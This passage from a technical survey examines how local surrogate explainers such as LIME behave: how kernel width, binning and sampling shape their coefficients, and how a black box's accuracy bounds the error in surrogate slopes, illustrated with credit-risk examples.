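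With noise-free responses, the points scatter around the fitted line only because f is curved. A smooth f is closer to straight in a narrower window, so the sampling error shrinks with h. In direct regression, noise limits how small h can usefully be, but the surrogate's window has no comparable limit and can shrink to a point. A few well-placed queries would be enough to estimate the derivative of f at the case, but users usually want to know what the model does over some range around it, and the mathematics does not specify that range.

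### LIME's coefficients when the model is linear

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives what LIME returns when the black box is linear, f(x) = a·x + b. A linear model is a good test because its slopes a are already the correct explanation. The analysis keeps LIME's quartile bins but simplifies the method by assuming that the features are normally distributed with the same spread, and that the weights depend on the actual distance between points through a Gaussian kernel of width h.

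Rearranged, their formula for the coefficient of feature j is

βⱼ = aⱼ · (average of feature j inside the case's bin − its average outside the bin)

where both averages run over the weighted synthetic points. The coefficient is proportional to the slope aⱼ, so a feature with no slope gets a coefficient of zero. An actual run differs from the formula by a random error that shrinks as 1/√n with n queries.

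Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features, 10,000 synthetic points and a width of 1. The formula gives about 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and zero for the other eight, and 20 runs of LIME matched it. LIME found the right two features with the right signs. But one coefficient is almost three times the size of the other, even though the function's two slopes are equal in size, because the difference in brackets depends on where the case lies. They advise against reading much into the size of a coefficient.

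Repeating the experiment with a kernel width of 0.53 made the second feature disappear from the explanation. The first feature kept its coefficient, so the kernel had not simply become too narrow to work.

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature has a standard normal distribution and a slope of 10, and the case is at 0.432, in the third quartile bin (0 to 0.674). LIME draws points around the population average of 0, and the kernel gives more weight to those near the case, so the weighted points are centred between the two, at 0.432/(1 + h²). At h = 0.53 this centre is 0.337, the middle of the bin. The weighted average inside the bin then equals the weighted average outside it, and the coefficient is zero. The coefficient is 1.8 at h = 1 and −1.5 at h = 0.3, so as the kernel narrows, the coefficient of a feature that matters falls to zero and then takes the wrong sign.

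### Bins, trees and unused features

Garreau and von Luxburg also analysed the package's default weights, which depend only on how many bins a synthetic case shares with the real one. For a linear model, the surrogate's coefficient for a feature is the model's slope for that feature times the difference between the feature's average in the case's bin and the mean of its averages in the other bins. This coefficient doesn't depend on the kernel width, so the choice of width can no longer make it zero.

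The number of bins can reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. Suppose a feature is uniform between −10 and 10, the model's slope in that feature is 1, and the case being explained is at 1. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The case is in the third bin, so its coefficient is 2.5 minus the mean of the other three averages, or 3.3. With five bins, the case is in the middle bin, which has an average of 0. The other four bins also average 0, so the coefficient is zero. In an experiment with ten such features, going from four bins to five wiped out the entire explanation.

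Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for any bounded model, linear or not, LIME correctly gives a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise, to any feature the model never uses. This works because LIME draws each feature independently, so an unused feature gains no weight from being correlated with one the model does use.

The guarantee does not cover features that the model ignores only near the case. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) built a model that uses one pair of features when a switch feature is negative and another pair when it is positive. For cases on the negative side, LIME gave a non-zero score to a feature that matters only on the positive side. This happens because LIME's synthetic points lie on both sides of the switch, and the default weights are only slightly higher on the case's own side. With six features, four bins and a switch at the median, the other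 side holds about 48% of the total weight. A feature that the model uses only on that side therefore gets almost half the coefficient it would have if the model used it everywhere.

Decision trees produce a similar artefact. Suppose a model uses only age and debt ratio, and predicts the same risk for everyone except applicants in both the youngest quartile and the highest debt quartile, whose predicted risk is 40 points higher. For a middle-aged applicant in the highest debt quartile, no change in the debt ratio would alter the score, yet the default settings give the debt ratio a coefficient of about +9 points. For a young applicant in the high-risk group, the coefficient is about +14. This happens because the middle-aged applicant shares a debt bin with that group, and a difference in age counts as a single mismatch whether it is one year or forty. Garreau and von Luxburg found such artefacts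 in the explanations of a tree fitted to a single bump, and their formula also covers random forests. They expect the effect to be weaker with many features, because cases then line up with such a region less often.

### A different slope for every width

Switching off the bins removes these artefacts but leaves the width to choose. Suppose the black box has learned a rising trend with a ripple on top, so that at a debt ratio of 0.3 + u it predicts

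f = 0.17 + 0.4u − 0.03 sin(20u)

The ripple moves the predicted risk by at most three percentage points. With equal weights inside the window and unlimited queries, a linear surrogate at a debt ratio of 0.3 gives these results:

| h | Debt ratios in the window | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
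| 0.30 | 0 to 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.94 |

None of these slopes contains estimation error. Lowering the applicant's debt ratio from 30% to 27% raises the predicted risk from 17.0% to 17.5%, as the narrowest window implies, while lowering it to 10% reduces the predicted risk to 6.7%, as the wider windows imply. Each window width defines a different quantity, and more queries only make the estimate of that quantity more precise.

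Fidelity does not identify the right width either. The narrowest and widest windows both have an R² above 0.9, but their slopes have opposite signs. Scoring each width on fresh queries would not help, because the surrogate fits a smooth f almost perfectly once the window is small enough. Direct regression uses held-out outcomes to choose the bandwidth, but those outcomes do not show which range of f the applicant cares about.

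Amoukou and Brunel measured how much the kernel width matters on real data, using the German credit dataset of 1,000 loans with 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the loans and explained its predictions for the rest with two kernel widths: the median distance between pairs of cases, which is a common rule of thumb, and half that distance. Halving the width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. This is a large effect for a setting that most users never change, but the figure overstates how often a firm conclusion reverses, because some of these coefficients were probably close to zero, where sampling noise alone can change the sign.

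### How local is the default?

*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) gives LIME's default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 inside the square root, which makes the width about 15% larger. Scaling the width with the square root of the number of features keeps the weights from shrinking towards zero as features are added, because distances between points grow at the same rate. The width does not depend on the model or the case being explained.

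With binning off and every feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the points that LIME draws around the average training case still follow a normal distribution after the kernel weights them. With ten features, the default kernel width is 2.37, and the weighted points have a standard deviation of 0.92 on each feature, compared with 1 before weighting. The centre of the weighted points is only 15% of the way from the average case to the applicant. With one feature it would be 64%, and with fifty only 3%.

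If the points are normally distributed, the slope of the best linear fit equals the average slope of f over the distribution (Stein's lemma). With ten features, a default LIME coefficient is therefore the model's average slope over nearly the whole population, shifted slightly towards the applicant. Two very different applicants will get similar explanations even if the model treats them differently. Centring the sampling on the applicant corrects the location but leaves the points almost as widely spread.

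The version with bins is no more local. A synthetic case that shares no bins with the applicant still gets 41% of the weight given to a case that shares every bin, regardless of the number of features.

Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless consider the default satisfactory and recommend wide kernels. In the version with bins, all coefficients shrink to zero as the width does, and at intermediate widths they can change sign, as one feature's coefficient did for a model of wine quality. Above a certain width they stabilize, because the kernel gives near and far points almost the same weight. The explanation may then satisfy a user who wants an overall description of the model, but it has little to do with the individual case.

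### Where to put the queries

Narrowing the kernel without changing where the points are drawn from wastes most of them. For an applicant who is one standard deviation from the average on each of ten features, 5,000 queries drawn around the average case have an effective sample size of about 3,700 at the default width, about 220 at a width of 1, and about 1 at a width of 0.5. This is the same shortage of neighbours that limits direct regression, but here only the sampling scheme causes it. An analyst who draws the points from the intended neighbourhood needs no weights, so all 5,000 count equally.

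Laugel and colleagues argue that the neighbourhood should not even be centred on the case. They trained a random forest to separate two interlocking half-moons of points and applied LIME to three widely separated cases. The boundary between the classes runs in a different direction near each case, but LIME's linear boundaries had similar slopes, closer to the overall trend than the local one, because features that matter everywhere had masked those that matter only near the case.

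Their alternative first searches in spheres of increasing radius around the case to find the nearest point that the black box puts in the other class. It then draws points uniformly from a ball around that border point and fits the surrogate to the black box's predictions there. Invented applicants drawn around a refused applicant may all be refused too, in which case they contain no information about how to get accepted, but a ball around the border point contains both decisions.

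To compare methods, they measured how well each surrogate reproduced the black box's classes in a ball around the case, with a radius of 5% of the distance to the farthest point in the data. On a credit dataset, tuning LIME's kernel width to the dataset raised the average score only from 0.67 to 0.70, while sampling near the boundary raised it to 0.85. Boundary sampling had the highest score on all five datasets, though on the half-moons it beat tuned LIME by only 0.97 to 0.96.

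Laugel and colleagues change what the surrogate describes as well as how it is sampled. Their surrogate describes the direction of the nearest decision boundary, which matters to an applicant who wants the refusal reversed. It does not estimate how the predicted risk changes at the applicant's current position, and the two can differ if the boundary is far away. The method also needs a radius for the ball around the border point, so the user must still choose a neighbourhood size.

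Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, plotted the neighbourhoods that six methods generate to explain the same prediction by one neural network. The neighbourhoods look very different because some methods sample around the case, while others sample near the boundary or recombine feature values from the training data. The literature has no agreed objective for ranking the methods. Poyiadzi and colleagues trace the confusion to researchers who proposed solutions before defining the problem. A customer comparing their application with similar successful ones needs different information from a regulator looking for discrimination, and each need would have to be turned into a mathematical objective before anyone could say which neighbourhood serves it.

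### Reporting a range of widths

Since the analyst can easily query the model many times, they do not have to pick one neighbourhood size. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, propose fitting surrogates over a range of sizes and showing the user how the coefficients change. They define a surrogate's coverage as the size of the region it describes. More coverage is better, other things being equal, because the explanation holds for more cases, but a simple surrogate usually loses fidelity as its region grows.

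Their main example is again a neural network trained on half-moons. They drew 2,000 points uniformly from balls of decreasing radius around one case and fitted a logistic regression in each. The coefficient of the first feature was positive in the largest ball and negative in the smaller ones, and it hardly changed between the two smallest. To separate real changes from sampling error, they also fitted 500 surrogates per radius, each to a fresh draw of 200 points, and plotted the mean coefficient with a band of one standard deviation.

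In the ripple example, such a plot would show the slope rising from about −0.2 in the smallest windows, through zero near h = 0.1, to 0.45 at h = 0.3. This is more useful to the applicant than any single number because it shows that small and large reductions in debt have opposite effects on the score. If the coefficient keeps its sign and rough size over every plausible width, the choice of width matters little. More features require more plots, and Poyiadzi and colleagues expect larger samples to be necessary. A ball also treats all features alike, though an applicant may be able to change some of them a lot and others not at all.

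### When 100 queries beat 100,000

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) define a good explanation more formally and make the neighbourhood part of the definition. They convert every feature into yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the debt ratio falls in a given quartile. They then create each synthetic case by flipping each of the real case's indicators with a fixed probability. At the setting they use most, 27% of indicators flip on average. They sample directly from this distribution, so the queries need no kernel weights.

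Koriche and colleagues explain a case with a linear formula that must have at most k non-zero coefficients, usually five, and must reproduce the black box's prediction for that case exactly, a condition they call anchoring. LIME can meet the limit on coefficients, but its formula generally gives a different value from the black box's prediction for the case. The two differed in all 160 LIME explanations they computed, for neural networks trained on 16 datasets.

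They judge explanations by two errors. The fidelity error is the mean squared gap between the formula and the black box over the neighbourhood, divided by four. The relevance error is calculated only from synthetic cases for which the formula gives the same value as for the real case. It measures how far the black box's predictions for those cases differ from its prediction for the real one. For a classifier, this is the share of those cases that get a different decision.

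With 5,000 queries, LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact method on 14 of the 16 datasets, as expected, since LIME does not have to satisfy the anchoring condition. But LIME did worse on relevance on 15 datasets and tied on the other. On a credit approval dataset, 4.3% of the matching cases got a different decision under LIME's explanation, compared with 0.7% under the exact method's.

They then varied the number of queries from 100 to 100,000 on four datasets. The relevance error of their own methods fell until it levelled off at between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, where the only remaining error came from the imperfect fit of a five-coefficient formula. LIME's error stayed roughly flat. On all four datasets, their methods had a lower relevance error with 100 queries than LIME had with 100,000.

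The relevance error hardly depends on the size of the coefficients, so this result does not mean that LIME needs a thousand times as many queries to measure a slope. Unless several coefficients cancel, a synthetic case gets the same value from the formula as the real case only if the two match on every feature the formula uses. The error therefore mainly reflects whether holding the chosen features fixed is enough to keep the prediction from changing. LIME does not optimise for that, and extra queries cannot correct the mismatch, so its curve is flat. Koriche and colleagues attribute the flat curve to the missing anchor.

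If each indicator flips with probability p, the relevance error of an anchored explanation with k coefficients is at most (1/(1 − p))ᵏ times its fidelity error. For five coefficients and p = 0.27, this factor is 4.8, and in the experiments the ratio never exceeded 2. The bound does not cover LIME, whose ratio reached 5.2 on the dataset with the most features. The guarantees on the number of queries are much looser. For one census dataset, the theorem for the faster algorithm requires around 10¹¹ queries, but a few thousand were enough in practice.

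The flip probability plays the same role as LIME's kernel width, and Koriche and colleagues let the user choose it. On the census data, reducing it from 50% to 15% cut the relevance error to about a third. The explanation becomes more reliable, but over a smaller set of cases, which may not be the set the user had in mind.

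## What the black box's accuracy implies for the surrogate

With enough queries, an analyst can measure the slope of f in a given neighbourhood almost exactly. A regulator who wants the slope of m can rely on that measurement only as far as f follows m near the applicant. How much the two slopes can differ depends on the width of the neighbourhood and on the local excess error δ, the root mean squared gap between f and m in that neighbourhood.

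### From an error in f to an error in the slope

Imagine two local fits with the same points and weights. One uses the black box's outputs f as responses, and the other uses the true averages m. Nobody can run the second fit, because m is unknown, but a short calculation limits how far apart the two slopes can be. Let h be the standard deviation of the weighted points along each feature. (For a flat window that extends a distance w to each side, h is w/√3.)

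1. With unlimited queries, the least-squares slopes are b = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, r(a)), where a is a random point from the neighbourhood, Σ is the covariance matrix of such points and r is the response. With one feature, this is the covariance of feature and response divided by the variance of the feature.
2. Covariance is linear in the response, so subtracting the fit to m from the fit to f leaves Σ⁻¹ cov(a, e(a)), where e = f − m is the black box's error.
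3. If the features are uncorrelated in the neighbourhood and each has variance h², then Σ = h²I, and the two slopes for feature j differ by cov(aⱼ, e)/h².
4. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of aⱼ is h, and that of e is at most δ.

The difference is therefore at most hδ/h², which gives

|slope of the fit to f − slope of the fit to m| ≤ δ/h

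*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves the formula in the first step for a version of LIME that has no bins and draws its queries from a normal distribution around the case. The other steps depend on f only through δ, so the limit holds for any kind of black box. The fourth step also works along any direction in feature space, so δ/h limits the length of the whole vector of slope errors, however many features there are.

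The earlier black box that computes 0.23 − 0.2x when the true risk is 0.05 + 0.4x reaches this limit exactly. Its error is −0.6(x − 0.3), which is zero at a debt ratio of 0.3. In a neighbourhood around that point with h = 0.1, δ is 0.06 and δ/h is 0.6, which equals the difference between the slopes of −0.2 and 0.4.

Errors of other shapes do less harm. If a model overstates everyone's risk by ten percentage points, all its slopes are still correct, because a constant has no covariance with any feature. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) calls predictive accuracy a necessary condition for explanations to match the data-generating process. Its simulations link accuracy to better explanations, but the example of a constant error shows that accuracy is not strictly necessary. Errors are harmful when they trend across the neighbourhood. Heavily regularised models are prone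 to such errors, because a penalty that flattens the model's slopes makes the error grow steadily from one side of the neighbourhood to the other.

Correlated features loosen the limit. For a single coefficient, h becomes the part of that feature's spread that the other features do not predict. If two features have a correlation of 0.95 among the points, this part is 0.31h, and the limit is 3.2 times as large. An analyst can avoid the problem by drawing the features of synthetic points independently of each other, but a surrogate fitted at observed points is subject to the correlations in the records.

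### Narrow windows need accurate models

Halving h doubles the limit unless δ also halves, which requires the excess error inside the neighbourhood to fall to a quarter of its previous value. If the surrogate has to describe m as well as f, too small a window magnifies the black box's errors, and too large a window brings back the misfit caused by the curvature of m.

In the earlier example, the true risk is 0.17 + 0.4u + 0.6u² + u³ at a debt ratio of 0.3 + u. With a normally distributed neighbourhood, the misfit in the slope is 3h², so the total error is at most δ/h + 3h². If the model misses the true risk by two percentage points (δ = 0.02), this bound is smallest at h = 0.15, where it is 0.20, half the true slope of 0.4. At h = 0.05 the bound exceeds 0.4, so the analyst could not be sure of the slope's sign. If δ were half a percentage point, the smallest bound would be 0.08, at h = 0.09.

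Fan, Wang and Zhao (2024), in *Conditional nonparametric variable screening by neural factor regression*, prove a result of the same form. To test whether a feature affects the outcome once other features are known, they need the derivative of a neural network's predictions. They smooth the network's output along that feature with a kernel of width h, then differentiate. The root mean squared error of this derivative is at most a constant times the network's error divided by h, plus the bias from smoothing. The constant does not depend on the network, so the result covers any regression method. Ausset and colleagues' bound for direct regression likewise divides the noise by the radius of the neighbourhood.

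Fan and colleagues also suggest a way to choose h. They split the data into, say, five parts, train one network on four parts and another on the fifth, and pick the h at which the first network's smoothed slopes best match the second's unsmoothed slopes. The second network's slopes are poor estimates of the true slopes, but the comparison is still useful because their errors come from different data. The method works as long as the two networks don't share a systematic error, which comparing them can't detect.

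### Accurate on average, wrong near the applicant

A lender usually knows its model's accuracy over the whole portfolio, while the limit on the slope depends on accuracy near one applicant. Suppose the neighbourhood holds a share π of the data. The overall excess error is then

π · δ² + (1 − π) · (mean squared gap elsewhere)

The second term cannot be negative, so δ² is at most the excess error divided by π. It reaches that value when the model is perfect everywhere else.

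For example, if the outcome and the features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and the excess error is 0.01, the model would have an R² of 99% on a noise-free outcome. If the error is spread evenly, δ is 0.1, and with h = 0.25 the slope is off by at most 0.4. But if the neighbourhood holds 1% of the data and all the error falls inside it, δ is 1 and the limit is 4, which is four times the steepest slope that a straight-line relationship with one feature could have on this scale.

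Concentrating the error multiplies the limit by 1/√π, which is ten in this case. Real errors are rarely so concentrated, but they do gather where the training data are thin or the pattern is unusual. If self-employed applicants under 25 make up 1% of a lender's data, the model's predictions for them could be quite wrong with almost no effect on its overall score.

Narrowing the window makes this worse in two ways, because it reduces both h and π. With ten features and evenly spread data, π is proportional to h¹⁰. Halving h then multiplies the limit by 64, with a factor of 2 from dividing by h and a factor of 32 from the fall in π. Anyone who wants evidence that f is accurate nearby therefore faces the same shortage of neighbours.

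The result Fan and colleagues prove avoids the factor 1/√π because it averages the squared slope error over all cases. Good overall accuracy therefore implies good slopes for most applicants when h is not too small. It gives much less assurance about any particular applicant, whose slope may be one of the few that are badly wrong.

### What test scores reveal about δ

The lender sees only the test error, the mean squared difference between predictions and held-out outcomes. Like the cross-validation score, it includes both the excess error and the noise variance σ². Ding, Duan and colleagues (2024) use the same decomposition in *Semi-Supervised Deep Sobolev Regression*.

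Suppose 17% of borrowers default and their true risks have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The variance of the outcome is then 0.141, with 0.010 due to differences in risk and 0.131 due to noise. Even a perfect model would have an R² of only 7.1%, and a model that misses the true risk by two percentage points would have an R² of 6.8%. The second model's excess error is 4% of the variance in true risk, so it follows the true risk closely despite its low R².

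If noise makes up only 1% of the outcome's variance, a model with an R² of 90% has an excess error of 9% of the total variance, which is about the same share of the variance of m. Relative to the variance of m, this model is less accurate than the loan model. A high R² does limit the overall excess error, but as the worked example showed, even a model with an R² of 99% can have a large error near one case.

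Comparing two models on the same test set is more informative, because σ² is the same for both, but it still requires many outcomes. A lender would need about 5,000 held-out loans to distinguish the loan model with the two-point error from a perfect one, if the difference in test error must be twice its standard error. Making the same comparison within a neighbourhood that holds 1% of the data would require about 500,000 held-out loans in total.

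Classification accuracy is even less useful, because it depends only on which side of a threshold each prediction falls. For debt ratios between 0 and 0.6, the black box f = 0.23 − 0.2x never predicts a risk above 23%, and the true risk m never exceeds 29%. At a 50% threshold, both f and m classify every applicant as a future repayer, so they have the same accuracy even though their slopes have opposite signs.

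In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) start with any two-class classifier and almost any unrelated function g, and construct a second classifier. It gives every input the same label as the first, but its score has the same gradient as g except close to the decision boundary. The construction shifts g up or down by a constant within each region so that the labels match, which doesn't change the gradient there.

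Ordinary training can also produce networks with similar accuracy but different gradients. On a German credit-risk dataset, Black and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their random starting values or in a single training record. Networks with similar accuracy agreed on fewer than two of their five most important features on average, as measured by their gradients. Across the datasets in the study, averaging several networks roughly doubled the agreement on key measures. Averaging should help surrogates too, because the slope of an averaged model is the average of the models' slopes, so errors specific to one training run partly cancel.

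Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the sources of this randomness. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data or the dropout pattern (which random units are switched off during training) in each pool. They then compared explanations from near-optimal networks that predicted the same class for the same input. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the least agreement about which features mattered most. On images, agreement differed less among the three sources.

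The lender can check the surrogate for such disagreement by retraining its model, which requires no new outcomes. If two equally accurate models have local slopes that differ by 0.6, at least one of those slopes differs by at least 0.3 from the slope of the same fit on m, and that model's δ must be at least 0.3h. Agreement is weaker evidence, since models trained on the same data with the same method may all have the same error.

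### Accurate values with wrong slopes

Even a model that is accurate everywhere can have wildly wrong derivatives. Suppose the black box has learned the true risk plus a tiny, fast ripple:

f(x) = m(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The black box f differs from the true function by a ripple, 0.01 sin(1000x), so its predictions are never off by more than one percentage point, and its root mean squared error is 0.007. But the derivative of the ripple is 10 cos(1000x), so the slope of f can be off by as much as 10 when the true slope is 0.4.

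A surrogate with a wide enough window removes this error. In a normally distributed neighbourhood, its slope is the average derivative, and the ripple contributes 10 cos(1000x₀) · exp(−(1000h)²/2). At a point where the ripple is steepest, this gives:

| h | Local excess error δ | Limit δ/h | Actual error in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0071 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.002 | 0.0071 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
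| 0.001 | 0.0066 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0044 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

One full wave of the ripple is 0.006 wide. At h = 0.01 the neighbourhood covers several waves, which cancel, so the slope is far more accurate than the limit guarantees. At h = 0.0005 it covers only part of one wave, so the ripple looks like a steep trend and the error in the slope almost reaches the limit.

More training data need not remove such ripples. Ding and colleagues give the example of sin(nx)/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows while its derivative, cos(nx), keeps swinging between −1 and 1. Estimates can therefore converge to the right function without their slopes converging to the right slopes.

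Fan and colleagues build a neural network that behaves this way. It has L layers of three units each and computes a sawtooth with 2^L straight segments. Each extra layer halves the height of the teeth and doubles their number, so the slope of every segment stays at 2 or −2. With ten layers, the output is always within 0.002 of zero. Ordinary training may never produce this network, but its squared error would be nearly the same as that of a network with no slope. Fan and colleagues add that such oscillation comes from depth and is not specific to the activation function.

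*Sparse deep neural networks for nonparametric estimation in high-dimensional sparse regression* (2024) supports the same conclusion by identifying conditions under which the derivatives do converge. It requires a limit on the derivatives' size in addition to convergence of the predictions, and the guaranteed rate for the derivatives is slower than for the predictions by a factor of n^(1/4). It also recommends a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, a common choice that makes a network piecewise linear.

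Reporting the exact derivative of the black box at the case is therefore risky for someone interested in m. Fitting a line over a wider neighbourhood smooths the black box, much as Fan and colleagues do deliberately.

### Training a model for its slopes

The developer can also make the black box smoother during training. Sobolev regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the gradient to the usual squared error:

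mean of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ · mean of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

The penalty does not use outcomes, so Ding and colleagues also compute it at unlabelled points, such as applicants with no repayment record. Their networks use a squared version of ReLU, which has a continuous derivative.

According to their equation for the large-sample solution, if the data are evenly distributed and the true function is a wave sin(kx), the penalised fit is approximately sin(kx)/(1 + λk²). With λ = 0.005, the value in one of their experiments, a ripple with k = 1000 shrinks to a five-thousandth of its height. A slow wave that completes one cycle between 0 and 1 loses 16% of its height and slope. The penalty thus replaces large, erratic slope errors with a smaller, systematic bias towards zero.

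In that experiment, they fitted a curve to 40 noisy observations and used another 1,000 unlabelled points for the penalty. An ordinary network followed the curve well over most of the range, but its derivative was inaccurate and unstable near both ends. The penalised network estimated both the curve and its derivative well, though the derivative was again least accurate near the ends. This is a single one-dimensional example with little noise, so it is very different from a credit file.

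Ding and colleagues also prove that the gradient converges, assuming among other things that the true function flattens out at the edge of the data. The guaranteed rate is slower than Stone's optimal rate. With ten features and two derivatives, halving the gradient's squared error takes about 512 times as much data at the guaranteed rate, compared with 128 times at the optimal rate. If only a few features matter, the guaranteed rate depends on how many matter instead of the total number.

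A stronger version, Sobolev training, also fits the network to known gradient values. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, tested it on problems that involve minimising a function computed by a slow simulation. The solver trains a network on the points already evaluated, uses it to choose the next step, and accepts that step only if the true function falls enough. When Bian and Xie removed the gradient term from the training objective, the share of accepted steps fell from 70% to 15%.

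Bian and Xie also compared two ways of using the network on 117 problems. The basic solver alone solved 67 to high accuracy. It solved 84 when it used the network to suggest steps and accepted them only if they held up against the true function, but only 65 when the network's gradient replaced its own estimate. A regulator who takes a surrogate's slope as the slope of m is using the black box in the second way, since no test against the truth filters out a bad slope. They also found that the network's error did not vanish as the neighbourhood shrank. With classical interpolation models, which the solver refits to new points as the region gets smaller, the gradient error can be guaranteed to shrink with the radius. There is no such guarantee for a black box that stays fixed while the analyst narrows the window.

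Sobolev training needs gradients of the true function, which a simulation can supply. *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026) notes that ordinary squared-error training may be insufficient when a later task needs accurate derivatives, but that derivative data take more computation to generate. Loan data contain no derivatives, because each borrower has one debt ratio and one outcome. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) adds that, even where gradients are available, theory has not yet established which prediction problems benefit from them.

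### Queries where there are no data

The calculation with π assumed that the neighbourhood's points follow the distribution of the data. Synthetic queries usually do not. Let κ be the largest ratio, anywhere in the neighbourhood, of the density of the queries to the density of the data. Ding and colleagues use such a ratio to carry errors over from one distribution to another. Applied here, it means that δ² is at most κ times the overall excess error, and the limit on the slope becomes

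√(κ · excess error) / h

A window that keeps the data's distribution has κ = 1/π, which gives the earlier result. If many queries fall where data are rare, κ can be much larger.

Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the queries are normally distributed around the average case with h = 0.25. Then κ is 4 with one feature and about a million with ten. For a model whose overall error is two percentage points, the limit on the slope error rises from 0.16 with one feature to 82 with ten. The limit of 82 is useless because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, which already limits the slope error to 4.

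Correlations between features can make κ infinite, because LIME ignores them when it draws its points. With ten features, binning off and the default kernel, κ is infinite once two normally distributed features have a correlation above about 0.15. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) compared LIME's synthetic points with the training data on real datasets and found, using a statistical test, that their distributions differed significantly. In some cases, a larger difference was associated with lower fidelity to the black box.

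A model can even predict every real applicant's risk exactly and still yield wrong slopes. For example, a credit file might list the debt ratio twice, once from the applicant and once from a credit bureau, with the two always equal. If the true risk rises by 0.4 per unit of the ratio, a model with slopes of 2.4 on the first entry and −2 on the second predicts that risk exactly, so its excess error is zero. A surrogate that varies the two entries separately returns 2.4 and −2 with an R² of 1. These slopes describe the model correctly but not borrowers, since no borrower has two different debt ratios.

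For such inputs m is undefined, because there are no people whose outcomes it could average. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) notes that points outside the data distribution have no natural labels, so it is unclear how to measure a model's performance there. It also describes how a malicious developer can exploit this by detecting LIME's unusual queries and answering them differently from real ones, so that a biased model appears fair.

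*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* suggests fitting the surrogate at training records near the case instead. A lender could add refused applicants to those records, since the surrogate needs only the black box's outputs.

But the lender can't check the model's accuracy on refused applicants, such as the one with the 17% risk, because it has no outcomes for them. If the lender turns down everyone with similar features, the density of labelled data in that neighbourhood is zero and κ is infinite. The test error on granted loans, however low, then doesn't limit how far the surrogate's slope can be from the slope of m for this applicant.

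## When learning from a model's outputs beats learning from the data

Near a single case, noise in the outcomes often distorts a direct local regression more than the black box's errors distort a local surrogate. The surrogate can then estimate the slope of m more accurately, even when the regression uses the same records that trained the black box. The black box has no additional data, but its assumptions about the shape of m let distant outcomes influence the slope near the case.

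In the earlier example, 6,000 loans have debt ratios spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, and the true slope at a ratio of 0.3 is 0.4. A direct regression on the 1,000 loans within 0.05 of that ratio has a standard error of 0.416. If the black box is a straight line fitted to all 6,000 loans, a surrogate returns the slope of that line, however narrow the surrogate's window. This slope has a standard error of 0.028 and a bias of 0.054 from the curvature of m. Its total error is 0.061, about a seventh of the direct regression's.

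The surrogate is more accurate because the black box in effect used a wider window. A direct regression with the best window for the slope would do slightly better, with an error of 0.053. But with ten features, no narrow window contains many observations, while a straight-line model with ten independent features would still estimate each slope with a standard error of about 0.028. An analyst could fit the same straight-line model directly to the outcomes, but that regression would no longer be local.

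In many models, including kernel smoothing and ridge regression, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, f(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x)yᵢ. The surrogate's slope is a weighted sum of predictions, so it is also a weighted sum of outcomes. Direct regression uses only borrowers inside the window, while the surrogate gives weight to every borrower who influenced a prediction there. Spreading the weight over more borrowers averages out more noise, but it adds bias if the distant ones follow a different pattern.

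### From born-again trees to distillation

In 1996, Leo Breiman and Nong Shang applied this idea by using an ensemble of decision trees to create a new dataset. They then grew a single "born-again" tree on it that was nearly as accurate as the ensemble. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) credits this work with the observation that a model trained on another model's outputs can outperform one trained on the original data, because the outputs contain less noise. Since 2015, researchers have called the approach knowledge distillation. A large "teacher" model predicts probabilities, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce them. A local surrogate is a student with very few coefficients that has to match its teacher only in a small region.

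Menon and colleagues offered a statistical explanation in 2021, which Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) review in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*. A borrower's record shows only a default or a repayment, while the student has to learn the probability of default. If the teacher supplies the true probability, the student's targets have the same average as the recorded outcomes but a lower variance. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) traces this to the law of total variance:

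Var(y) = Var(m(x)) + average of Var(y | x)

In the earlier loan portfolio, training on the true risks would remove the second part of the variance, which is 0.131 of the total 0.141, or 93%.

A real teacher only estimates these probabilities, so the student avoids the noise in the data but inherits the teacher's errors. The best teacher has the best probability estimates, and it may not be the most accurate classifier. In an earlier example, f and m classified every applicant identically although their slopes had opposite signs. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (Li and He, 2026) analyses a linear example in which the teacher's bias, the teacher's variance and the student's limited capacity appear as separate terms. For a local surrogate, the capacity term is the error from using a straight line.

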